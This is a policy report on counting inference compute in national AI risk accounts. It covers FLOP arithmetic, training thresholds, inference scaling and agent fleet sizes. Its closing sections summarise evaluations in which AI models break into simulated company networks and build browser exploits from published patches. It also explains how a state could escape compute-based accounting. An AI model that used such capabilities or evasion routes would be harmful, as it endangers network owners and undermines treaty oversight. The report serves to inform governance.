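# Counting inference compute in national AI risk accounting

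## Compute, chip stocks and a state's share of AI risk

A national risk account for artificial intelligence would tally how much each state adds to the risk that AI poses to the world. Parties to a treaty could use it to scale each state's duties, such as how many inspections it accepts or how many chips it may buy. No such account is in force. Whoever drew one up would first have to decide what to count. Most laws and proposals so far count the computation that developers use to train AI models, but many of the world's AI chips run existing models instead.

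Suppose two states each own a million AI chips of the same type. One uses them to train new models, while the other only runs finished models for its companies, ministries and citizens. If duties were based on the number of chips, both states would have the same duties. If only training compute were counted, the first state's use would count towards its total, but the second state's total would be zero, whatever its models were doing. The dispute over inference is about whether the second state's total should be zero.

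### Terms and units

A current AI model consists mostly of its *weights*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these as numbers that scale the signals passing between a network's artificial neurons. In *training*, the developer sets or changes the weights by repeatedly running data through the model, measuring the error and adjusting the weights to reduce it. *Inference* is running the model with fixed weights to answer a prompt. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task in many steps, each of which requires more inference.

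*Compute* can mean the computation that chips do or their capacity to do it. Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the computation behind a model to the distance a car has travelled. Totals are often written as 1e25 or 1e26, meaning a 1 followed by 25 or 26 zeros.

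The number of operations a job takes depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, uses the common rule of thumb that passing one token (a word or part of one) forward through a model takes about two operations for each weight in use. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six. Inference needs only the forward pass.

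A 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion active weights takes about 2e14 FLOP, so a training run of 1e26 FLOP uses as much compute as 500 billion such answers. A service with 500 million users who each ask for ten answers a day would use that much compute in 100 days. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, total inference compute for widely used systems could exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

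Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents rather than number of chips. The unit is named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the 8-bit format because developers now use it widely for inference, and the major laboratories also use it for training.

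H100-equivalents measure chips' rated speed but not their memory or the links between them, on which inference depends heavily. In Epoch AI's *AI chips* figures of November 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A treaty body that tracked only H100-equivalents would have missed much of that growth.

### Stock, flow and event

A *stock* is what a state has on a given date: its chips, or their combined speed. A *flow* is the number of operations those chips perform over a period, such as a year. An *event* is a single job with a beginning and an end, such as a training run. In terms of the car, these are the fleet, the distance it covers in a year, and one trip. The two states in the example have the same stock and may well have a similar flow, but only one has any training events.

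To get from a stock to a flow, multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, by the time, and by utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Nvidia specifies 1.979e15 8-bit operations per second for the H100, and a year has about 3.15e7 seconds. At 30% utilisation:

1.979e15 × 3.15e7 × 0.30 ≈ 1.9e22 operations per chip per year

A million H100-equivalents therefore do about 1.9e28 operations a year. A training run of 1e26 FLOP uses about 0.5% of that, which is about two days of work for all the chips. The largest training run known by mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5e26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which the same chips could do in about ten days.

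Both the precision (8-bit) and the utilisation (30%) are assumptions. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models, and they put the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers near 1e15, about half the 8-bit figure. The results move accordingly:

| Number format | Utilisation | Operations per year, one million H100-equivalents | Share used by one run of 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
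| 8-bit | 60% | 3.7e28 | 0.3% |
| 8-bit | 30% | 1.9e28 | 0.5% |
| 8-bit | 20% | 1.2e28 | 0.8% |
| 16-bit | 30% | 9.4e27 | 1.1% |
| 16-bit | 20% | 6.2e27 | 1.6% |

The figure in the top row is six times the figure in the bottom row, for the same chips. The range of 20% to 60% describes chips that are busy with training. Over a year, chips also sit idle or wait for repairs, and inference may not reach the same share of peak speed. An account of yearly operations would need either measured utilisation from every large data centre or an agreed default, and states would have an interest in arguing for a low default.

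A state could also roughly double its flow by lowering the precision of its work from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and a count of its chips would show no change. The increase is probably real, at least for training. Erben and colleagues note that a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations, so the number of operations seems to matter more than their format. If that holds down to 8 bits, the state really could do about twice as much as before.

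A single training run also reveals little about a state's compute. If the training state reports one run of 1e26 FLOP, that accounts for only half a percent of its chips' annual compute. The rest might be further runs, failed experiments or inference on a huge scale. The state that only runs models could complete such a run in a few days if it decided to, provided that enough of its chips were close together and connected by fast links. That potential is reflected in its chip stock but not in its training record, which is empty.

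### What the account would measure

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A state's *risk contribution* is the part of the risk to the whole world, not just to its own population, that exists because of AI activity for which the state is responsible. In principle, one could measure it by multiplying the probability of each kind of harm by its severity, adding up the results, and comparing the total with what it would be if that state's AI activity stopped.

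Lawmakers have set some thresholds for severity. According to CSIS, current American state bills on the most advanced models define catastrophic risk by more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and cover risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The European Union's rules cover a wider set of harms, including disruption of infrastructure and violations of rights. Probability is much harder to estimate because there is no long record of AI catastrophes, and dividing it among states is harder still.

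Compute is an appealing proxy because it is expensive and physical, and few companies make the chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of total AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. Epoch AI values an H100 at about $25,000, so a million would cost about $25 billion, excluding buildings and power lines. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a treaty body would have few firms to question.

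Rough national figures already exist. The world's stock of AI compute passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If risk were assigned by chip count alone, the United States would be responsible for roughly seven tenths of the world's AI risk. A treaty would most need precise estimates of smuggled chips, but these are very uncertain. Estimates for chips smuggled into China through 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also points out that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, since many customers rent computing power from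 abroad.

A proxy also has to track what it stands for, and the argument that compute tracks risk is based on training compute. Scaling laws, regularities measured across many models, relate more training compute to fewer errors, and more capable models can do more damage. Even for training compute, the link is loose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, and it treats a threshold as a filter for closer scrutiny, not a measure of harm. Erben and colleagues concede to one critic, Sara Hooker, that smaller models will come to match what once took far more compute, but they still regard training compute as the best proxy available before a model's release.

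Counting inference compute has the same practical advantages as counting training compute, because a chip costs the same and comes from the same factory whether it trains a model or runs one. The link between compute and danger is less clear for inference. A year of translating menus can use as many operations as a year of agents searching for flaws in other countries' software. Inference may well add risk, because a model can often do more when it reasons for longer and many copies can work as agents at once, but a scaling law for training is not evidence of that.

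### What existing thresholds count

The best-known legal test is in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 1e25 FLOP of cumulative training computation. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed both rules and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them attaches any obligation to inference.

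Newer American laws follow the same pattern. California's frontier-model law, SB 53, adopted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, and most of its duties fall only on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, at first took a different approach, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's (IAPP, *The new frontier*). The two laws now share the same compute threshold and revenue test (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so running a model there can bring it under the law, but how much it runs makes no difference.

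Two provisions come closer to what a national account would need. Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report any computing cluster with a peak capacity above 1e20 FLOP/s, which is about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed or 100,000 at 16-bit. This rule covered a stock of compute, but it applied to companies and lapsed with the rest of the order. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below 1e25 FLOP. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, include the model's number of parameters, the size of its data set, its training compute and its reach. A model with many users presumably does a lot of inference, so European law does take deployment into account, but only when the Commission assesses an individual model, and nobody adds up the inference compute.

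A treaty body could not use any of these rules to calculate a country's total, because they only sort individual models into those above a threshold and those below it. Suppose developers in one country carried out fifty training runs of 9e25 FLOP each. Together the runs would occupy about a quarter of a million chips for a year, at the 30% utilisation assumed above, but none would cross the American threshold. A national total would have to count operations or chips rather than models above a threshold.

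The reason for leaving inference out does not apply to states either. Erben and colleagues explain that downstream users adopt the techniques that spend more compute at inference, so these techniques fall outside thresholds aimed at model developers. They allow that a combined count of training and inference could be useful in other contexts. The exclusion is sensible for developers, since a company cannot know in advance how much its customers will run its model. But a state can regulate the developers, the data centres and many of the users on its territory, so a treaty could hold it to a total that no single developer controls. Current law is therefore a weak precedent for omitting inference from a national account, though this does not show that inference should be included.

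## How longer reasoning at inference substitutes for training

*Inference scaling* means letting a trained model compute for longer on a task to get a better result. To the extent that this can replace training, a state could report little training compute even though its models perform like ones that took far more compute to train, and an account that counted only training compute would not capture that extra capability.

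### How extra computation improves an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. A model that writes out intermediate steps before answering therefore does more computation, and it can notice and correct its mistakes. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the *reasoning models*, which developers train to work this way. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that on some science and mathematics tests, an ordinary model of similar size would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model.

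Another method, *repeated sampling*, has the model attempt the same task many times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance of success per attempt, p, is 5%, 45 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. If p is 0.1%, reaching 90% takes about 2,300 attempts, and if p is zero, more attempts don't help. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of evidence on how to divide computing resources, attaches the same condition to a comparison of training with inference, that the smaller model must already have some success on the task.

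Repeated sampling also requires a way to pick out the right attempt. Common methods are a majority vote, automatic tests, and asking a model to judge. A poor method can waste most of the extra computation, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* The model GLM-5 wrote three candidate programs for each of 100 programming tasks. For 88 tasks at least one candidate was correct, but when GLM-5 itself judged the candidates, it submitted a correct program for only 55, mostly because it often failed to name a choice. Running the candidates on the example tests in the task description, and keeping the one that passed the most, raised the total to 87. Repeated sampling therefore works best where answers are easy to check, as in many kinds of programming and in breaking into computers, where an attacker can usually see whether an attack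 has worked.

*Search* builds a solution in steps, exploring many possible continuations and concentrating on the promising ones. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used its neural network to guide a search through thousands of possible lines of play. Search raised its estimated rating from 3,055, about the level of a professional player, to 5,185 without any change to the network's weights, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025).

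### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, drew the consequence for regulation in February 2025. Laws that use training compute assume that it separates the few models that could be dangerous from all the others. If inference scaling adds capability after training, a model below the line can perform like one above it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how far this goes, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

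effective orders = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

Ord's example is a model trained with 1e24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. If its operator uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute (four orders of magnitude), the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Ord rounds this to the level of a model trained with 1e27 FLOP, ten times California's threshold. An operator could use 100,000 times the usual inference compute on a handful of important problems and run the model normally for everything else.

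Ord cautions that many techniques for inference scaling reach a plateau beyond which more computation doesn't help, so a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. But he also notes that OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as the small reasoning model o1-mini, and that developers were quickly finding ways to push the plateaus back. In February, Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to "break" the whole approach of training thresholds. By October he had softened this to "complicate". He also added that models with a lot of training can use inference scaling too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training compute. *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, raises the same concern, which it calls the "threshold decoupling gap".

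Ord thinks it would be hard to fix the thresholds by adding inference. A training threshold regulates dangerous objects, while one that included inference would also depend on how people use them, so the same model could be above the threshold one day and below it the next. This is less of a problem for a national account, which would not need to classify individual models.

### The exchange rate

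How much inference does it take to replace a given amount of training? Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI made the best-known early estimate in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They went through the available techniques one at a time and estimated how far each could shift compute between training and inference at constant performance. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their results, here in orders of magnitude:

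| Technique | Span in training compute | Span in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Tree search, as in Go programs | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Removing unimportant weights | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 |

Their rule of thumb was that each technique cuts either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude and raises the other by somewhat more than one. Later authors usually quote it as one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute for about one less of training compute. The last row is an exception that is important for risk. Where results are easy to check, training compute could be cut a thousandfold, but this took a millionfold increase in inference compute.

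Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis tests the rule on newer models. It came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 1e24 FLOP. Such a ban would be weak if states could make up for less training by using more compute at inference.

Ruiloba Portilla combined benchmark results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The analysis covers four tests: graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics, expert questions from many fields, and reasoning over long documents. It sorts the runs on each test into eight bands by the number of tokens the model produced, and into bands half an order of magnitude wide by training compute. It then averages the ten best scores in each band. Scores rise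 with the number of tokens and then level off. Models with more training compute generally score higher for the same number of tokens.

On a plot of training compute against inference tokens, lines of equal score are roughly L-shaped. Near the corner, a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other, but along either arm, adding more of one kind doesn't reduce the need for the other. On the long-document test, models trained with 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to reach the same score as models trained with 1e24 to 1e25 FLOP. The data are too sparse to draw the equal-score lines precisely.

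The exchange rate between training and inference compute comes from results on GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, models trained with about 1e25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 25), but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the range of one to two orders of magnitude given in 2023.

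Both counts are total output tokens for the whole test, not for a single answer, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* has 198 questions. If each model took the test once, the averages are about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question. They would be lower if the firm ran the test several times, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies for many of its tests. The ratio between the two models stays the same as long as both took the test equally often.

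A score of 70% is also no longer impressive. Experts with doctorates reach 65% on these questions, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 96.3%. The exchange rate describes a level of ability that the leading models passed some time ago, and it might be worse near the frontier, where weaker models may not solve any problems for longer reasoning to build on. In addition, the ten best runs in a band come from different companies and years. Newer models have better training methods as well as more compute, and the averages cannot separate the two effects.

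Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b avoids part of this problem. OpenAI released both models on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much compute to train. It scored higher on every test at any number of tokens, but which model gained more from thinking longer depended on the test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, a given proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer support, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to gain more on the harder tests. Each estimate of these gains uses only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so the exact ratios mean little, but the pattern suggests that inference is a poorer substitute for training on hard tasks.

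Ruiloba Portilla lists further limits. The training compute of most closed models is an estimate, the tests lean towards science and mathematics, and the data include no repeated sampling with selection. Leaving out repeated sampling probably makes inference look less useful than it is, because this method had by far the widest span in the 2023 estimates when answers are easy to check.

### From tokens to operations

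A national account would count operations rather than tokens. Each token takes about two operations per active weight, so a small model uses fewer operations per token than a large one. The number of inference FLOP needed to replace each training FLOP therefore depends on how much smaller the less-trained model is.

For ordinary training, the best size for a model grows with roughly the square root of its training compute, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens for each weight. At six operations per weight and token, a model with N weights then takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations to train. A run of 1e25 FLOP gives a model with about 289 billion weights, and a run of 1e24 FLOP one with about 91 billion. Taking the GPQA averages of 560 and 8,100 tokens per question:

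Larger model: 2 × 2.89e11 × 560 ≈ 3.2e14 FLOP per question

Smaller model: 2 × 9.1e10 × 8,100 ≈ 1.5e15 FLOP per question

The smaller model generates 14 times as many tokens but uses only about 4.5 times as many operations. In FLOP, replacing one order of magnitude of training compute therefore takes about 0.7 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

Real models often depart from the square-root rule. The two gpt-oss models activate only some of their weights for each token, 3.6 billion in the smaller model and 5.1 billion in the larger. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train but uses only 1.4 times as much per token. At that ratio, the same 14-fold increase in tokens would mean ten times as many operations. Developers who expect heavy use also have a reason to make models smaller than the rule suggests. Roberts and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 106 small models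 and found that, for a fixed inference budget, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more data, because each attempt used less compute and the budget allowed more attempts. A treaty that counts FLOP therefore cannot simply adopt an exchange rate measured in tokens.

### When the saving runs out

A developer pays for training once and for extra inference on every task. In the example, the state that trains the smaller model saves 9e24 FLOP at the start. It then spends about 1.15e15 FLOP more on each question than it would have spent with the larger model. The saving is used up after:

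9e24 ÷ 1.15e15 ≈ 7.8 billion questions

That number is large for a laboratory, but the service with 500 million users in the earlier example would reach it in less than two days. The number falls in proportion as tasks get longer. If the larger model would need a million tokens for a task, as an agent might, the saving lasts for only about 4.4 million tasks.

The result varies with the exchange rate and the difference in size, but not dramatically. The table shows the result for each combination of the two possible readings of the GPQA result and the two size differences, with the larger model fixed at 289 billion weights.

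| Extra tokens for the smaller model | Larger model's size relative to the smaller | Extra operations per task | Saving used up after (560-token questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-fold | 3.2 times | 4.5-fold | 7.8 billion |
| 25-fold | 3.2 times | 7.9-fold | 4.0 billion |
| 14-fold | 1.4 times | 10-fold | 3.0 billion |
| 25-fold | 1.4 times | 18-fold | 1.7 billion |

A state that wants to serve its whole population thus has little reason to avoid training, because it would use less compute overall by training more and using less inference. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If the two trade off evenly, ten times more training allows ten times less inference, and the total falls from 101 units to 20. The total is lowest when training and inference use about the same amount of compute. By this logic, commercial developers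 will keep up their training even if no law requires them to report it, and their training compute will stay a rough guide to what their models can do.

The incentive is the opposite for a state that needs only a few answers. Suppose it again has Ord's model, trained with 1e24 FLOP and run at 10,000 times the usual inference. If the model has the 91 billion weights assumed above and a normal answer is 560 tokens long, each amplified answer takes about 1e18 FLOP. A thousand of them take 1e21, a thousandth of the compute used to train the model. If the gains from inference did not plateau, the state would have a thousand answers at the level of a 1e27 model for about a thousandth of the compute needed to train that larger model. Counting inference would barely help to detect this, because the extra operations would be lost when the national total was rounded. Inference scaling for a few important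 tasks is a problem for any account based on compute, whether it counts training, inference or both.

### Do diminishing returns keep training decisive?

Whether an account needs to include inference scaling therefore depends mostly on how soon the gains plateau. If they plateau early, a state's training compute limits what its models can do, and the account could leave out inference scaling without missing much. Ruiloba Portilla comes close to this view, concluding that training thresholds remain useful because returns to inference diminished among models from every half-year in the data. However, on most of the four tests, the number of tokens at which scores peaked grew over time. All four also consist of self-contained questions, while much of the concern about risk involves long tasks. Epoch AI likewise holds that inference compute can be traded for training compute only within a limited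 range, though that range often covers a few orders of magnitude.

The British government's AI Security Institute has tested harder tasks with much higher token limits. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks, with limits between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On a test of medical conversations, tokens beyond the usual limit added almost nothing. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, nearly doubling a limit of 16 million tokens added 0.3 points.

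The hacking results are the most relevant to risk. All ten models that attempted a set of 71 hacking exercises were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The models could try again until they succeeded, and the software told them when they had. This set-up would overstate a model's ability at many jobs, but a real attacker gets much the same feedback from the target.

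Large inference budgets can widen the gap between models, so these curves do not show that a weak model can catch up with a strong one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earliest, while most of the newer ones kept improving. In most of the tests, newer models also solved more of the hardest tasks, and did so more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues compared generations of models rather than amounts of training compute, so some of the newer models' advantage may come from better training methods.

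Yang and colleagues tested more directly whether extra inference lets cheap models catch up. They gave five cheap models up to four times the normal output budget and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. In programming, only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched Opus, and it did so without any extra budget. It solved 99 of 100 tasks, as many as Opus did once the researchers had supplied a missing software library. The other four solved fewer even with extra inference; the closest, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 97 with two attempts at each task. In mathematics, extra inference raised Flash's score from 46 to 52 of 60 problems, against 57 for Opus. On tasks that required an agent to operate several apps, the best cheap model completed 82 of 160, against 148 for Opus, and on difficult command-line tasks the best completed 3 of 30, against 13.

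This is evidence that inference replaces training poorly in agent work, but it is weaker than the scores suggest. The models had four times the inference compute, well below the 14-fold increase that the GPQA data imply is needed to match a tenfold increase in training compute. Some of the cheap models failed to follow the planning procedure, so their scores are little guide to what more inference compute would have achieved. Even with a larger budget, an agent cannot always discard a bad attempt, because its actions may already have changed the files or accounts it is working on.

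*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports a different kind of limit in agents that try to improve other AI models by further training. When the goal was a better score on school mathematics, the agents made about 90% of their progress in the first half of their token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder goals they reached a ceiling. More tokens helped them carry out their initial strategy better, but they kept to it even where the task called for a different one.

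Small models can nevertheless do surprisingly well in a narrow field. QED-Nano, a model with only 4 billion weights, writes proofs for mathematical olympiad problems. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, report that its score on one set of such problems rose from 40% to 57%, close to that of Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro, when they let it use up to 2 million tokens per problem. They had trained it to work this way, in repeated rounds of reasoning and summarising, and had also taught it with proofs written by a model of 685 billion weights. The small model's own training compute therefore leaves out much of the computation behind its ability, and a state without access to such a teacher might not be able to copy the result.

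Returns can diminish because of how an operator uses the tokens. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up chip software. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use, and compared them with starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. Making ten times as many independent attempts always adds 400 points, because if one person makes ten attempts and another makes one, the first person will have the best result ten times out of eleven. The points measure rank, so a 400-point gain can be a tiny improvement in the solution.

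All four agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens. Several at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, which means they were learning from their earlier work on the problem, but by the end all of them gained less than that. Once the gain falls below 400 points, an operator does better to start new sessions than to continue the old one. On the packing problem, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens among three parallel sessions and scored 264 points higher than with a single long session. Ten short sessions did worse than either because each stopped while the agent was still learning quickly.

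## How large numbers of running agents add to risk

Besides letting one agent work longer, an operator can run more agents, which gets more done without making the model more capable. In the time one copy needs to probe one computer network, a thousand copies can probe a thousand. Ord calls the number of copies that the available chips can run at once a key parameter for AI governance, because it affects how much a new model changes the world on the day it is ready. The chips that trained the model can start running it as soon as training ends, and Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that they could run "millions" of copies.

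### Estimating the size of a fleet

The number of agents that a state's chips can run at the same time is:

agents running at once = chips used for inference × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) supplies figures for the last two terms. It estimates how fast two recent Nvidia chips, the GB200 and the GB300, could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. The analysts calculated the speed from the chips' specifications and then corrected it using 111 measured runs of an earlier Kimi model. A rack of 72 GB200s produces about 400,000 tokens per second if each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. That is about 5,600 tokens per second per chip. Epoch AI assumes that each user expects at least 35 tokens per second, so a million chips could run:

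1,000,000 × 5,600 ÷ 35 = 160 million agents

This figure is too high for most agent work, because an agent's input includes files, web pages and a record of its earlier steps, and long inputs slow the chips down. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s by the end of 2025. The figures in the table are Epoch AI's estimates of these chips' total output, divided by the number of chips and by 35 tokens per second.

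| Input for each 1,000 tokens of output | Output of all 3.4 million chips, tokens per second | Agents per chip | Agents on a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 170 | 170 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 50 | 50 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 4 | 4 million |

The table is based on the assumption that all the chips run inference. If only a third of a state's chips did so, its fleet would be a third as large. The table also treats every agent as writing without a break. Real agents often wait for a program to finish or a page to load, so a chip could serve more of them than the table shows. The bottom row may also be too low because the chips in Epoch AI's model process the whole input again for each answer. In long conversations, chips can reuse work from earlier turns, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that measures chip performance.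 On the other hand, the leading closed models may be larger than Kimi K2.6 and therefore slower. The figure of 4 million agents could easily be several times too high or too low.

The number of agents a state can run depends as much on its choice of model as on its number of chips. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projects how many chips manufacturers could make from the memory produced between 2025 and 2027. Running day and night on those chips, agents based on today's most capable models could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, which implies roughly 33 million to 170 million agents. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, or 11 to 57 times as many, if they used a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. A treaty body that knew only a state's chip count could not tell which of these fleets the state had.

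Fleet size is also a poor measure of how much work gets done. If every agent reasons for 100 times as long on each task, the same fleet completes a hundredth as many tasks.

### Cyberattacks

How harm grows with the number of agents depends on what they attack. Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p. If N agents attack N different networks, the expected number of break-ins is N × p, so doubling the number of agents doubles the damage until the vulnerable targets run out. If they all attack the same network, the chance that at least one gets in follows the formula for repeated sampling and levels off quickly when p is high.

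For at least one well-protected network, p is now high. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices and, unlike AISI's earlier test networks, has no planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

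Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, and all twelve were against the same network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. An attack on a company with an alert security team would probably cost more and fail more often.

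Even so, the low cost is a serious problem for any account that adds up inference. At the median price, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs. Suppose each run occupied a whole rack of 72 chips for 15.4 hours. That estimate is far too high, because at $168 a run OpenAI would be charging 15 cents per chip-hour for chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Even then, a thousand runs would take 1.1 million chip-hours, which a state with a million such chips could supply in 67 minutes. That is 0.013% of the state's annual capacity, too little to detect given the uncertainty about utilisation.

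Weaker models can be cheaper still. AISI ran several models on its earlier test networks with 100 million tokens per run. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones in this test.

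Some attacks need to be worked out only once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had a newer open model, GLM 5.3, study published security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model used them to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Each attack was a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. Once the page exists, using it against more visitors takes no further inference. The researchers could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome, though they think a stronger model or better prompts might succeed.

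For the hardest attacks, the best model available matters more than the number of copies. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite". Running more copies of a model does not help if the model has no chance of success. OpenAI accordingly leaves the number of copies out of its definition of "Critical" cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

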